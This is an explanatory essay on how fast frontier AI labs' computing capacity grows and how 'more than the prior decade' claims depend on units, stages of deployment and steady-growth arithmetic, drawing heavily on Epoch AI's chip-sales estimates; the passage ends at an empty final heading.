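# How much computing power frontier AI labs are adding compared with all they had before, and whether it will keep doubling

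## What is counted when compute is compared

Compute is the computing power that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. It comes from specialised chips, which cloud companies and AI developers install by the hundred thousand in data centres. The developers of the most capable models are called frontier labs. According to a common comparison, these labs add more computing power in a single year than they gathered in the ten years before, and they are on course to double it again. What this means for the future of AI depends on whether the additions are really so large, whether the doubling will continue, and whether more compute still leads to more capable models. The answers to all three questions depend on what the comparison counts.

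People in the industry have made several similar claims. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, said of 2026 that "a humongous percentage of the world's compute was deployed this year", in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He added that the number of watts had not doubled. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, recalls in *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (2026) realising while he was there that "a single training run would cost more than all our previous experiments combined". Peter DeSantis of Amazon claimed that the company had doubled its computing capacity since 2022 and would double it again by the following year, according to Satariano, Mozur and colleagues in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*.

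Patel's claim is about the whole world's capacity, Suleyman's is about money and one training run, and DeSantis's is about a single company that supplies frontier labs with compute. DeSantis doesn't give a unit for his doubling. Any of these claims could be true while the others were false.

### Operations, speeds and stocks

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in the computer's version of scientific notation. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s is a rate, the number of these operations a chip can perform each second. Suleyman pictures a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP and the number of presses per second across the whole room is its FLOP/s.

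Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts most often use as a yardstick, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. At that speed, one H100 would complete about 6.2 × 10²² FLOP in a year. The largest models of 2025 took over 10²⁶ FLOP to train, by Suleyman's figure, which is a year's work for at least 1,600 H100s at peak speed.

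Installed capacity is a stock, the total speed of all the chips in place on a given day. Annual additions are a flow, the capacity that arrives in the course of a year. Calculations performed are what the stock turns out over time:

calculations performed = capacity × time × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed at which the chips really work.

The comparison is between a flow, the capacity added during a year, and a stock, the capacity in place when the year began. The two can be compared if they are in the same unit, because the stock is the sum of all earlier additions, less the chips that companies have since retired. "Doubling" can refer to either one. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* measures the capacity of the chips that vendors sell each quarter, so the doubling in its title refers to the flow. The stock can double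 even if the flow does not grow. For example, a fleet of 100 units that gains 50 units every year doubles in two years.

A hypothetical lab shows how much the choice of quantity matters. Over ten years it has installed 100,000 chips, each as fast as an H100. Each draws 1.5 kilowatts and cost $30,000, and on average they have been running for two years. This year the lab installs 60,000 newer chips at a steady rate. Each new chip is 2.5 times as fast as an old one, draws 2 kilowatts and costs $50,000.

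| Quantity | All earlier years | This year | This year ÷ earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips installed | 100,000 | 60,000 | 0.6 |
| Capacity installed, in H100s' worth of speed | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Power capacity | 150 megawatts | 120 megawatts | 0.8 |
| Money spent on chips | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion | 1.0 |
| Calculations performed, in H100-years of work | 200,000 | 175,000 | 0.9 |

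(The last row assumes that utilisation never changes. The old chips do 100,000 H100-years of work this year, and the new ones, which run for half the year on average, do 75,000.)

The capacity row is the only one in which the lab adds more than everything it had before. The example is invented, but its proportions are plausible. Epoch AI puts the H100 at about 1.45 kilowatts and its successor, the GB200, at about 2.1 kilowatts for 2.53 times the speed.

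Labs often state their compute in gigawatts. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), gives the company's compute only in that unit. To convert such a figure into computing speed, Epoch AI has to infer which chips OpenAI added each year from the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. It also has to judge whether the gigawatts measure the power drawn by the computing equipment alone or by the whole facility, including cooling, which is 1.1 to 1.7 times as large. It assigns a 90% probability to the computing equipment alone. Because each generation of chips does more computation per watt, recent additions look smaller when counted in gigawatts than when counted in speed.

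Spending can also mislead, because a company that buys chips pays for what it adds, while one that rents them pays every year for all the chips it rents, including old ones. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which includes capacity Anthropic already had in the spring. Comparing one year's rent with all earlier rent is therefore closer to comparing calculations performed than to comparing capacity. Prices also differ between labs. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's power capacity at the end of that year at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests, among other explanations, that Anthropic's chips were cheaper or that much of its growth came late in the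 year.

### The H100-equivalent and what it leaves out

Chips differ so much that counting them is a poor measure of computing power, so most analysts convert the counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as roughly two-thirds of an H100. *Compute Forecast*, from the forecasting project AI 2027, multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, but the two measures agree for the H100 (1,979 × 8 is about 15,800, the value AI 2027 uses).

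H100e measures a chip's peak arithmetic speed, but a chip also has to fetch numbers from memory before it can work on them. According to Suleyman, the processing power of leading chips rose about eightfold in recent years, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, rose about fourfold. For work limited by memory bandwidth, a newer chip is therefore less useful than its H100e rating suggests. Running a model to produce text is often limited in this way, and AI 2027 switches to memory bandwidth when it estimates how many AI research agents a company could run.

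The H100e count leaves out networking, however, so it can understate performance. Nvidia's NVL72 connects 72 chips in one rack so closely that they can act as a single machine, and Suleyman credits the design with speeding up some complex inference tasks as much as 30 times. The count would be the same if the 72 chips sat in separate buildings.

A chip's speed also depends on numerical precision, because it can process more numbers per second when they are shorter. Suleyman lists the H100 at 989 trillion operations per second, half of Epoch AI's figure, because his number is for 16-bit arithmetic and Epoch AI's is for 8-bit. He also says that everyone on Earth, doing one calculation per second, would need about 22 days to match one second of a GB300, a recent Nvidia chip. With eight billion people, this comes to about 15 quadrillion operations. Epoch AI rates the same chip at about 5 quadrillion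 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Suleyman's figure is about three times as high, which is consistent with 4-bit arithmetic.

Precision may also explain why estimates of progress per watt disagree. On Epoch AI's figures, the GB200 has about 1.8 times the H100's 8-bit speed per watt. Dylan Patel puts the gain at three to five times for the chips going into data centres in 2026, without naming a unit. Counting the GB300 in 4-bit operations and the H100 in 8-bit ones gives a gain of about five times, near the top of his range. How fair that comparison is depends on how much of the work can be done with 4-bit numbers.

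Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives some idea of how much these omissions matter. It combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip runs AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Capacity for that kind of work grew by a factor of 4.6, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew by a factor of 2.6. Measuring compute in H100e therefore understates the recent growth in how many agents the world can run.

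Epoch AI also does not model utilisation, meaning how heavily chips are used. It counts a chip as used when a lab has it available, even if it sometimes sits idle, so two labs with equal H100e can get quite different amounts of calculation from their chips.

### Whose compute it is

Epoch AI tracks five frontier labs, which it believes had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and Anthropic makes Claude. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of much larger companies. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, makes Grok and belongs to SpaceX.

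All five use their chips for two main purposes, training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a vast body of examples. Inference is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Labs also use a good deal of compute for research experiments that never become products, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* counts research, training and inference together. A lab's total therefore doesn't show how large its next training run will be, since the lab could double its capacity and use the whole increase to serve customers. Training and inference hardware is also beginning to diverge. OpenAI's first chip of its own design, presented in Sarah Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026), is for inference only.

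The compute a lab can use matters, and it differs greatly from the compute the lab owns. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their capacity and would be near the bottom of a ranking by ownership. They rent capacity from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, an arrangement Friar describes as "partnering rather than owning".

For labs inside larger companies, by contrast, ownership overstates the compute available to the lab. Google probably owns more AI compute than any other firm, but about half of it went to its cloud business in 2025. The cloud business uses part of that half to run Gemini for business customers and supplies part to outside companies, including Anthropic. Meta uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Neither company publishes its lab's share. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 DeepMind's share was between a third and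 two-thirds of Google's total, and that the share of Meta's lab was between a third and four-fifths of the chips Meta owned and had running.

Counting compute by use also means that a lab can gain compute without anyone building new capacity. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, or about 280,000 H100e. SpaceXAI lost the use of that capacity as it passed to Anthropic, so the world total did not change. Adding Anthropic's use to SpaceX's holdings would count the same chips twice.

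Some capacity is hard to assign to one company. Amazon sells access to Claude through its own cloud service, on its own machines. Dylan Patel counts that as Anthropic's compute, and so does Epoch AI, because Anthropic pays for the machines and books all the revenue. When Microsoft runs OpenAI models, Epoch AI does not count that as OpenAI's compute, because OpenAI did not pay for the machines and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI thinks this choice can shift the estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI by 10 to 25%.

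### From plan to running chip

A gigawatt of capacity announced in a press release may be years from operating. Planned capacity is what a company says it intends to have, but the company is not bound to the figure. Contracted capacity is what a lab has signed for, usually well before it needs it; Friar speaks of "commitments made years in advance", with the capital released in stages as demand appears. Delivered capacity consists of chips that have reached a buyer, and operating capacity consists of chips that are installed, powered and available for work.

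The gaps between these stages can be large. In 2025 Meta signed a contract with CoreWeave worth $14.2 billion through 2031. Epoch AI infers from CoreWeave's accounts that in early 2026 Meta was paying at most about a third of the yearly rate the contract implied, because most of the capacity had not yet come online.

Delivered chips also take time to come into use. CoreWeave once reported a gap of about three months between receiving hardware and first earning income from it, and had cut this to weeks by late 2025. Faults can lengthen the delay. Racks of GB200 chips overheated in early 2025, and many reportedly stood unused for months after cloud companies received them. The faster a fleet grows, the larger the share of it that is still waiting to be installed or being installed. Epoch AI's central estimate is that 69% of the chips Google owned at the end of 2025 were running.

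Even data sets from one organisation can count chips at different stages. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts chips that vendors have sold or delivered, whereas Epoch AI's figures for the labs count operating capacity. Dividing the labs' compute by that world total understates their share, because the total includes chips that have not been switched on. Comparing a lab's contracts for the coming years with the chips it has running today overstates the lab's growth, because the contracts may cover five years of deliveries and some replace older capacity as it is retired.

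## Why each doubling adds as much as everything before it

Once a lab counts all its chips in the same unit and at the same stage, it can fairly compare a year's additions with everything it had before. Which is larger depends almost entirely on how fast its compute is growing. Albert Bartlett, a physicist at the University of Colorado, explained the arithmetic of steady growth in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978), a paper about oil and coal.

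### From 1, 2, 4, 8 to a general rule

Bartlett retells the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked his king for one grain of wheat on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Every square gets one grain more than all the earlier squares put together. The fourth square, for example, gets 8 grains, while the first three hold 7 in total.

A lab that doubles its yearly additions, installing 1 unit of capacity in the first year and then 2, 4 and 8, adds 8 units in the fourth year to the 7 it already has. If its total capacity doubles each year instead, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the additions are 1, 2 and 4, and each equals the capacity already in place.

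For other rates of growth, let S be the capacity at the start of a year and g the annual growth factor, the number by which capacity multiplies during the year. The lab ends the year with gS, so it has added

gS − S = (g − 1) × S

If a lab has never retired a chip, its computing power at the start of a year equals everything it has ever installed. A lab that grows by a factor of 2.5 during the year adds 1.5 times that total, and one that grows by a factor of 1.5 adds half of it. This is true however fast the lab grew in earlier years.

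Data on chip sales give the additions rather than the total, so it helps to have the rule in a second form. Suppose a lab adds a units in its first year, and its additions then grow by a steady factor r. After n years its total, T, is

T = a + ar + ar² + … + arⁿ⁻¹

Multiplying everything by r moves each term one place along:

rT = ar + ar² + ar³ + … + arⁿ

Subtracting the first line from the second removes every term except the two at the ends, which leaves (r − 1)T = arⁿ − a. Since arⁿ is the amount the lab adds in the following year,

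next year's additions = (r − 1) × T + a

The leftover a corresponds to the extra grain on the chessboard. After a few years of fast growth it is too small to matter, so each year's additions are about r − 1 times the sum of all earlier additions.

When yearly additions have grown by the same factor for several years, total capacity grows by that factor too. If the growth of additions speeds up or slows down, the two factors can differ. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The year's additions were therefore twice the earlier stock, rather than the 1.7 times they would have been if the stock had also grown by a factor of 2.7.

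Calculations performed follow the same rule as long as utilisation stays constant. A fleet that is g times as large performs g times as many calculations in a year. The yearly totals then form a series like the one above, and each is g − 1 times the sum of all earlier ones. The appendix to Bartlett's paper has a formula for growth that runs continuously instead of in yearly steps. If a fleet performs c calculations a year now, and this rate grows continuously at a rate k, its total over the next t years is

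(c / k) × (eᵏᵗ − 1)

where e is about 2.718. If the rate has always grown at k, the total for all earlier time is c / k. Dividing one by the other gives eᵏᵗ − 1, which for a single year is g − 1 again.

The hypothetical lab with 100,000 old chips and 60,000 new ones seems to break this rule, with a ratio of 1.5 for capacity but only 0.9 for calculations, because its growth had just sped up. If it had been growing steadily by a factor of 2.5 a year, the chips in place at the start of the year would have been running for about 1.1 years on average. They had been running for two years, so the year's calculations were compared with a larger past total.

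When growth slows, a lab's yearly calculations fall less, relative to its past total, than its yearly additions of computing capacity do. If a lab's capacity has long grown by a factor of 2.5 a year and then grows by only 1.5, the lab adds half as much capacity that year as it already had. It still performs about 1.1 times as many calculations that year as in its whole past.

### From doubling times to ratios

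If computing power doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) each year. Subtracting 1 gives the ratio of the year's additions to the total at the start of the year. The last column of the table applies the same steady growth over ten years.

| Doubling time | Annual growth factor | Year's additions ÷ all earlier additions | Share of ten years' additions that falls in the last three |
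|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.41 | 0.41 | 67% |
| 12 months | 2 | 1 | 88% |
| 9 months | 2.5 | 1.5 | 94% |
| 7 months | 3.3 | 2.3 | 97% |
| 6 months | 4 | 3 | 98% |

Under steady growth, a lab adds more compute in one year than in all the years before only if its compute doubles in less than twelve months. A lab with a doubling time of two years takes two years to add as much as it had before. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that quarterly additions worldwide grow 2.5 times a year, which belongs in the nine-month row. An older Epoch AI estimate, that total capacity has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, belongs in the seven-month row.

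Bartlett recommends dividing 70 by the percentage growth per year to get the doubling time in years. This works well for oil use that grows by 7% a year, but not for compute that grows by a factor of 2.5, or 150%, a year. Dividing 70 by 150 gives less than six months, but the correct doubling time is nine. The shortcut assumes a continuous growth rate, which for a factor of 2.5 is about 92% a year, and dividing 70 by 92 does give nine months.

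The prediction that frontier labs will then double their compute again is demanding because each lab would have to add as much as it already has, including everything it added in its record year. The hypothetical lab added 150,000 H100e in its record year, going from 100,000 to 250,000. To double again, it has to add 250,000 the next year, two-thirds more than in the record year. If it only adds another 150,000, it reaches 400,000, a rise of 60%. If it doubles its yearly additions to 300,000, it reaches 550,000, 2.2 times what it had a year earlier.

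### Why "the prior decade" sounds stronger than it is

Ten years sounds like a long time in which to gather chips. Under fast growth, though, most of those years contribute almost nothing. Suppose a lab's additions grow by a factor of 2.5 a year and amount to 1 unit in the first year. Over ten years it adds

1, 2.5, 6.3, 15.6, 39, 98, 244, 610, 1,526 and 3,815 units

for a total of about 6,357. The last year alone holds 60% of this total, the last two years hold 84% and the last three hold 94%. The first five years together hold 1%. In the eleventh year the lab adds 9,537 units, which is 1.5 times the total for the decade.

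Those 9,537 units are also 1.6 times the total for the previous three years. Extending the comparison from three years to ten lowers the ratio only from 1.6 to 1.5, and extending it to a century would lower it by less than a thousandth more. "More than in the previous three years" would be nearly the same claim, but it would sound less impressive.

The growth needed to make each claim true is also similar. A lab's additions have to grow by 62% a year to exceed the total of the previous two years, 84% to exceed that of the previous three, just under 100% to exceed that of the previous ten, and 100% to exceed that of all previous years. If a lab adds more in one year than in the previous ten combined, its additions are roughly doubling each year or better, provided that growth has been fairly steady.

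### When growth is not steady

A lab's capacity can keep growing fast for a while after its yearly additions stop growing. Suppose a lab has long grown by a factor of 2.5 a year and now has 100 units of compute, 60 of them installed in the past year. If it keeps installing 60 units a year, its capacity grows by 60% in the next year, then by 38%, 27% and 21%. It doubles in 20 months, and the following doubling takes 40. So when its additions first stop growing, the lab can still truthfully say that it will double its compute in under two years. In its eleventh year, a lab that has added the same amount every year from the start adds one-tenth of what it already has.

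A one-off surge also distorts the ratio for years. In the next example, a lab's additions grow by 50% every year except one, when they jump sixfold.

| Year | Capacity at start of year | Additions | Additions ÷ capacity at start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 67 | 33 | 0.5 |
| Surge | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |
| One year later | 300 | 300 | 1.0 |
| Two years later | 600 | 450 | 0.75 |
| Three years later | 1,050 | 675 | 0.64 |

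One year after the surge, the lab installs as much computing power as it already had in total, although its yearly additions are growing by only 50%. If additions had always grown at that rate, the ratio of each year's additions to everything installed before would be 0.5. The ratio falls back towards 0.5 but is still well above it three years later, because the surge was so large compared with everything installed before it.

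Something similar may have happened to the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge after the release of ChatGPT, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The lingering effect of that surge would explain why the world's stock grew by a factor of 3 in 2025 while additions grew by a factor of 2.7, although the gap is small enough that it could come from errors in the estimates.

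Because labs retire old chips, they have less compute than they have installed over time. If a lab scraps every chip after four years and grows 2.5-fold a year, the last four years account for 97% of everything it ever installed. Counting only working chips then raises the ratio of a year's additions to prior compute from 1.5 to just 1.54. At 20% growth a year, the last four years account for only 52%. A year's additions then equal 39% of the prior working fleet but 20% of everything installed before, so it matters a lot which total someone means. Retirement also means a lab must install more to grow by a given factor. To go from 100 units to 200 while scrapping 10, it has to install 110.

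Four years is a reasonable guess for how long a chip remains useful for the most demanding work. For five chip designs, beginning with Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI measured the time from each design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Labs may keep chips for longer, because those too slow for frontier training can still run finished models, but at recent rates of growth keeping them hardly affects the total. Epoch AI found that when Nvidia's installed computing power was growing by a factor of about 2.3 a year, older generations tended to supply less than half of it about four years after their introduction.

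If a lab adds the same amount of computing power every year, retiring old chips eventually stops its growth. A lab that installs 60 units a year and scraps each chip after four years levels off at 240 units, because every new chip then replaces an old one.

The ratio is of little use for a new lab. In its first year, a lab has no earlier capacity to compare with, and in its second it can match everything it had before by installing the same amount again, without increasing its additions. According to Epoch AI, SpaceX's Colossus 1 doubled in under six months, from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025. If it had kept doubling at that pace, it would have passed a million H100e by May 2026, instead of the roughly 280,000 that Anthropic rented. The early doubling did not show how large Colossus 1 would become, although SpaceXAI was still growing and had built a much larger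 site nearby, Colossus 2.

### A growth rate in other words

The ratio of a lab's added computing capacity to all the capacity it had before equals its growth factor minus 1. If compute grew by a factor of 2.5 in a year, that year's additions were 1.5 times everything before. The ratio restates the growth factor, so it gives no further reason to expect growth to continue.

In a televised address, *The Energy Problem* (1977), President Jimmy Carter said that the world had used twice as much oil in the 1950s as in the 1940s, and that its use had doubled again in the 1960s. In each of those decades, he added, "more oil was consumed than in all of man's previous history combined". Bartlett showed that this follows from growth of 7% a year, which doubles consumption every ten years. He applied the same reasoning to electricity in the United States. If demand doubled in the next 10 to 12 years,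 as forecasters expected, the country would use about as much electricity in that time as in the whole previous history of the industry.

Oil use did not keep doubling every decade. Carter put the growth in demand at about 5% a year by 1977. If that rate had always applied, a decade's consumption would come to only 63% of everything before it. The world used about 60 million barrels a day in 1977. In 2025 it used 103 million, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), so growth has averaged about 1.1% a year since Carter's speech. If consumption had kept doubling every ten years, it would have reached almost 1.7 billion barrels a day. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that the same trend could not have continued.

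Burning a barrel of oil uses it up, while a lab can run a chip for years, so there is no fixed reserve of compute to exhaust. Bartlett expected the output of a non-renewable fuel to rise and then fall, but he thought the output of a renewable resource could level off and stay constant. If chip production levelled off in that way, labs would add a constant amount of compute each year, and their capacity would grow by a shrinking percentage. Bartlett also warned that his calculations of how long fuels would last under steady growth "are not predictions of the future".

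Bartlett also gives the example of bacteria that double in number every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:55 the bottle is only 3% full, and at 11:59 it is half full. In every minute up to noon, the colony adds as many bacteria as it already had. The ratio of new bacteria to existing ones stays at 1 throughout, so an observer who knew only that ratio would have no warning that growth was about to stop. Three more empty bottles of the same size would allow just two more minutes of growth.

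A record addition one year is a reason to expect at least as large an addition the next, because factories that made one year's chips can usually make as many again. For a lab that has been growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, adding the same amount again would still increase capacity by 60%. But this reasoning supports flat additions at most. For additions to keep growing, chipmakers have to expand production and data-centre builders have to find more power and money each year, and comparisons with the past decade can't establish whether they will.

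## How fast the world's AI computing capacity has grown

Comparing the AI computing capacity the world adds in a year with all it had before requires knowing how many AI chips exist, but chipmakers do not publish regular counts. Epoch AI publishes the most complete public estimates. It estimates the number of chips of each model from company accounts, occasional disclosures and analysts' reports, then converts those numbers into H100 equivalents (H100e).

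### From revenue to chip counts

Nvidia supplies more than 60% of the world's AI compute, so most of the total depends on how well Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* splits this revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and divides each model's share by its estimated average price to get the number of chips sold.

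The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Figures that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave in late 2025 provide a check. He said that by October Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper chips outside China and 6 million of the next generation, Blackwell. He counted both pieces of silicon in each Blackwell package, so the Blackwell figure is equivalent to 3 million packages. Epoch AI's model has 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 8% above Huang's figure for Hopper and 15% below his figure for Blackwell.

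Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and buys them through the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom took in about $20 billion from AI chips and networking in its 2025 financial year. About 65% of that came from custom processors, and Epoch AI estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of the custom processor revenue, or roughly $12 billion. Epoch estimates the price per chip by adding up the cost of the parts and applying Broadcom's profit margin of around 60%, so a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. This gives a price of about $12,000 for the TPUv7. One research firm put the price at $8,000. If that is right, Google got 50% more chips for the same money.

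Amazon's chips were the hardest for Epoch AI to estimate. It first estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, inferring this largely from the size of two data centres and a guess at their share of all Trainium2 chips. In February 2026 Amazon said that it had 1.4 million. The estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, but because a Trainium2 has only two-thirds of the computing power of an H100, the error was about 0.7 million H100e, less than 4% of the world total.

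Epoch AI estimates the American chipmaker AMD's chip sales from revenue and prices, as it does for Nvidia. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' counts. SemiAnalysis and the brokerage Bernstein put Huawei's 2025 output at 700,000 to 800,000 AI chips, while the US Commerce Department put it at 200,000. Epoch AI favors the higher figures, which it converts to about 530,000 H100e. The Chinese designer Cambricon, the newest addition to the data, sold about 110,000 of its main chip in 2025, too few to change the total noticeably, since each has roughly a quarter of an H100's computing power.

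Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* has estimates for Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023 and the other makers from 2024. It leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips, AI chips from Intel and from start-ups such as Cerebras, and gaming graphics cards. Epoch AI thinks the missing AI chips make up less than 10% of the world's stock. Most of its 90% confidence intervals extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate, though its first Trainium2 estimate was off by more than that.

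### Chips sold and chips running

In January 2026 Epoch AI put the total at more than 15 million H100e. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average power use of New York City, not counting servers and cooling. Epoch's count left out some sales from the last quarter of 2025. With those added, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of that year.

Fewer chips were running at the end of December than had been sold. In its reference case, Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts running one quarter after its sale, so the chips in operation at the end of December were those sold by the end of September, an estimated 16 million H100e. If installation takes two quarters, only the chips sold by the middle of the year were running, or about 12 million H100e.

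Between a fifth and two-fifths of all the AI compute ever sold may not yet have been switched on. The share is that large because chipmakers had sold more than half of the total within the previous year.

### One year against all the years before

Epoch AI publishes a central estimate of sales for each chip in each quarter, and adding these up gives the world's sales by year. Its January 2026 data covers only part of the last quarter of 2025. For that quarter, figures from Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, total 4.5 million H100e for the five largest makers.

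| Period | Sold in the period (million H100e) | Sold earlier, since 2022 (million H100e) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 2025 | 14 | 6.9 | 2.1 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 20 | 12 | 1.6 |

In 2025, chipmakers sold about twice as much computing power as in all earlier years combined, tripling the world's stock. The last row is calculated differently, from Epoch AI's estimate that the 8-bit speed of all AI chips ever sold rose by a factor of 2.6 between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, as reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("The total capacity of AI chips grew 4.6-fold in a year"). Sales in that year were therefore 1.6 times all earlier sales combined. Since chipmakers had sold about 12 million H100e by the middle of 2025, the total a year later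 was around 32 million.

In each of the two most recent periods, the world added more AI computing capacity than it had before. The ratio of added to prior capacity has fallen, though, and will settle near 1.5 if quarterly sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

The ratio for 2023 is too high because the data leaves out everything sold before 2022, but this hardly affects the ratio for 2025. Even if the world had bought as much AI compute before 2022 as it did in 2022 and 2023 together, sales in 2025 would still have been 1.7 times all earlier sales. The actual amount bought before 2022 was surely smaller, since chips were much slower and few companies wanted them.

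Only large and unlikely errors in the estimates would reverse the result. Epoch AI would need to have overstated 2025 sales by a factor of more than 1.4 and understated all earlier sales by the same factor. It uses similar methods for every year, so a mistake about prices or margins would probably skew both numbers in the same direction. Huang's figures suggest that Epoch AI actually underestimated 2025 sales, since its model has too few Blackwells and Nvidia sold most of its Blackwells that year. The result for the year to June 2026 is less secure, because opposite errors by a factor of about 1.3 each would bring its ratio down to 1.

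The comparison is also at least as strong when only chips in operation are counted, as long as the installation delay stays the same. With a delay of one quarter, the operating stock rose from 5.0 million H100e at the end of 2024 to 16.5 million at the end of 2025, so the year added 2.3 times the capacity already running. This ratio is higher than the one for sales because chips that started running in 2025 were sold a quarter earlier, when growth was faster. If the delay grew from one quarter to two during 2025, the operating stock reached only 12.6 million and the ratio was 1.5.

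### From seven months to nine

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. The lower estimate of 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, followed in October. The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different years, so they don't show that growth slowed sharply during 2026.

Both figures describe the flow of new chips. Epoch AI described the January figure as growth in total capacity, but it fitted the trend to the compute sold in each quarter since the start of 2022. It took the logarithm of each quarter's sales, which turns steady percentage growth into a straight line, and fitted a line to the results. The 90% confidence interval for annual growth was 2.7 to 4.1 times.

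Sales growth slowed over the period. Quarterly sales in H100e grew by a factor of 5.9 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2023, 3.6 over the next year, and about 2.4 over the year after that. The January figure comes from fitting a single line, which averages these rates, so it is too low for 2023 and too high for 2025. Its confidence interval does not account for this, because it covers only the uncertainty in the line's slope and assumes that a single line is the right shape.

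Some of the measured growth in 2024 also came from adding companies to the data. The series includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from the start of that year, as if they had sold nothing before. Epoch AI considered the effect on the growth rate minimal because it estimated that the three companies accounted for less than 10% of production in early 2024. In its quarterly figures, however, they account for about 25% of the compute sold in the first quarter of 2024, partly because those figures still include the inflated count of Trainium2. Without the three companies, the compute sold at the end of 2024 was 2.9 times that of a year earlier, instead of 3.6 times.

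The October estimate, by Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, avoids both problems because Epoch AI now treats the years since 2024 separately from 2023, when capacity grew roughly sixfold. Its figure of 2.5 is the better measure of how fast the world is adding compute today.

It is harder to tell whether growth has slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence that it has, but the evidence is not statistically significant. Chip sales grow unevenly, so a few weak quarters are not enough to establish a slowdown. In 2025, for example, sales rose by 43% in the first quarter, 12% in the second and 28% in the third. Epoch AI also suggests that there may have been a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia had started shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of its fiscal quarter in July 2026.

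Shipments of Google's chips, called TPUs, grew much faster over the summer. Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The number of chips rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful models. The 2 million H100e is slightly more than all the makers in Epoch AI's data sold in the last quarter of 2024. A general slowdown is still possible, since this is one quarter from one supplier, but it is less likely than the Nvidia figures alone would suggest.

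Older data suggests that 2.5-fold growth a year is normal and that 2023 was an exception. An earlier study by Epoch AI tracked the largest AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, which is also 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips in a leading machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year, which together account for the 2.5-fold growth, allowing for rounding. Epoch AI's older estimate of the total computing power of all installed Nvidia chips gives growth of 2.3-fold a year since 2019.

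The three figures measure different things. The supercomputer study measured individual machines in 16-bit arithmetic and covered only about 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The Nvidia series measures the total capacity at a given time, not the amount added over a period. Still, all three figures fall between 2.3 and 2.5 despite resting on rather different evidence, which is encouraging for the current estimate.

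The largest AI data centres have recently grown faster than the world's total capacity. In August 2024 the largest was a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, with 80,000 H100e. Since then the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. That rate doesn't directly measure global growth, because a company can break the record by putting more of its new chips in one place.

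### Counting chips, watts, dollars or agents

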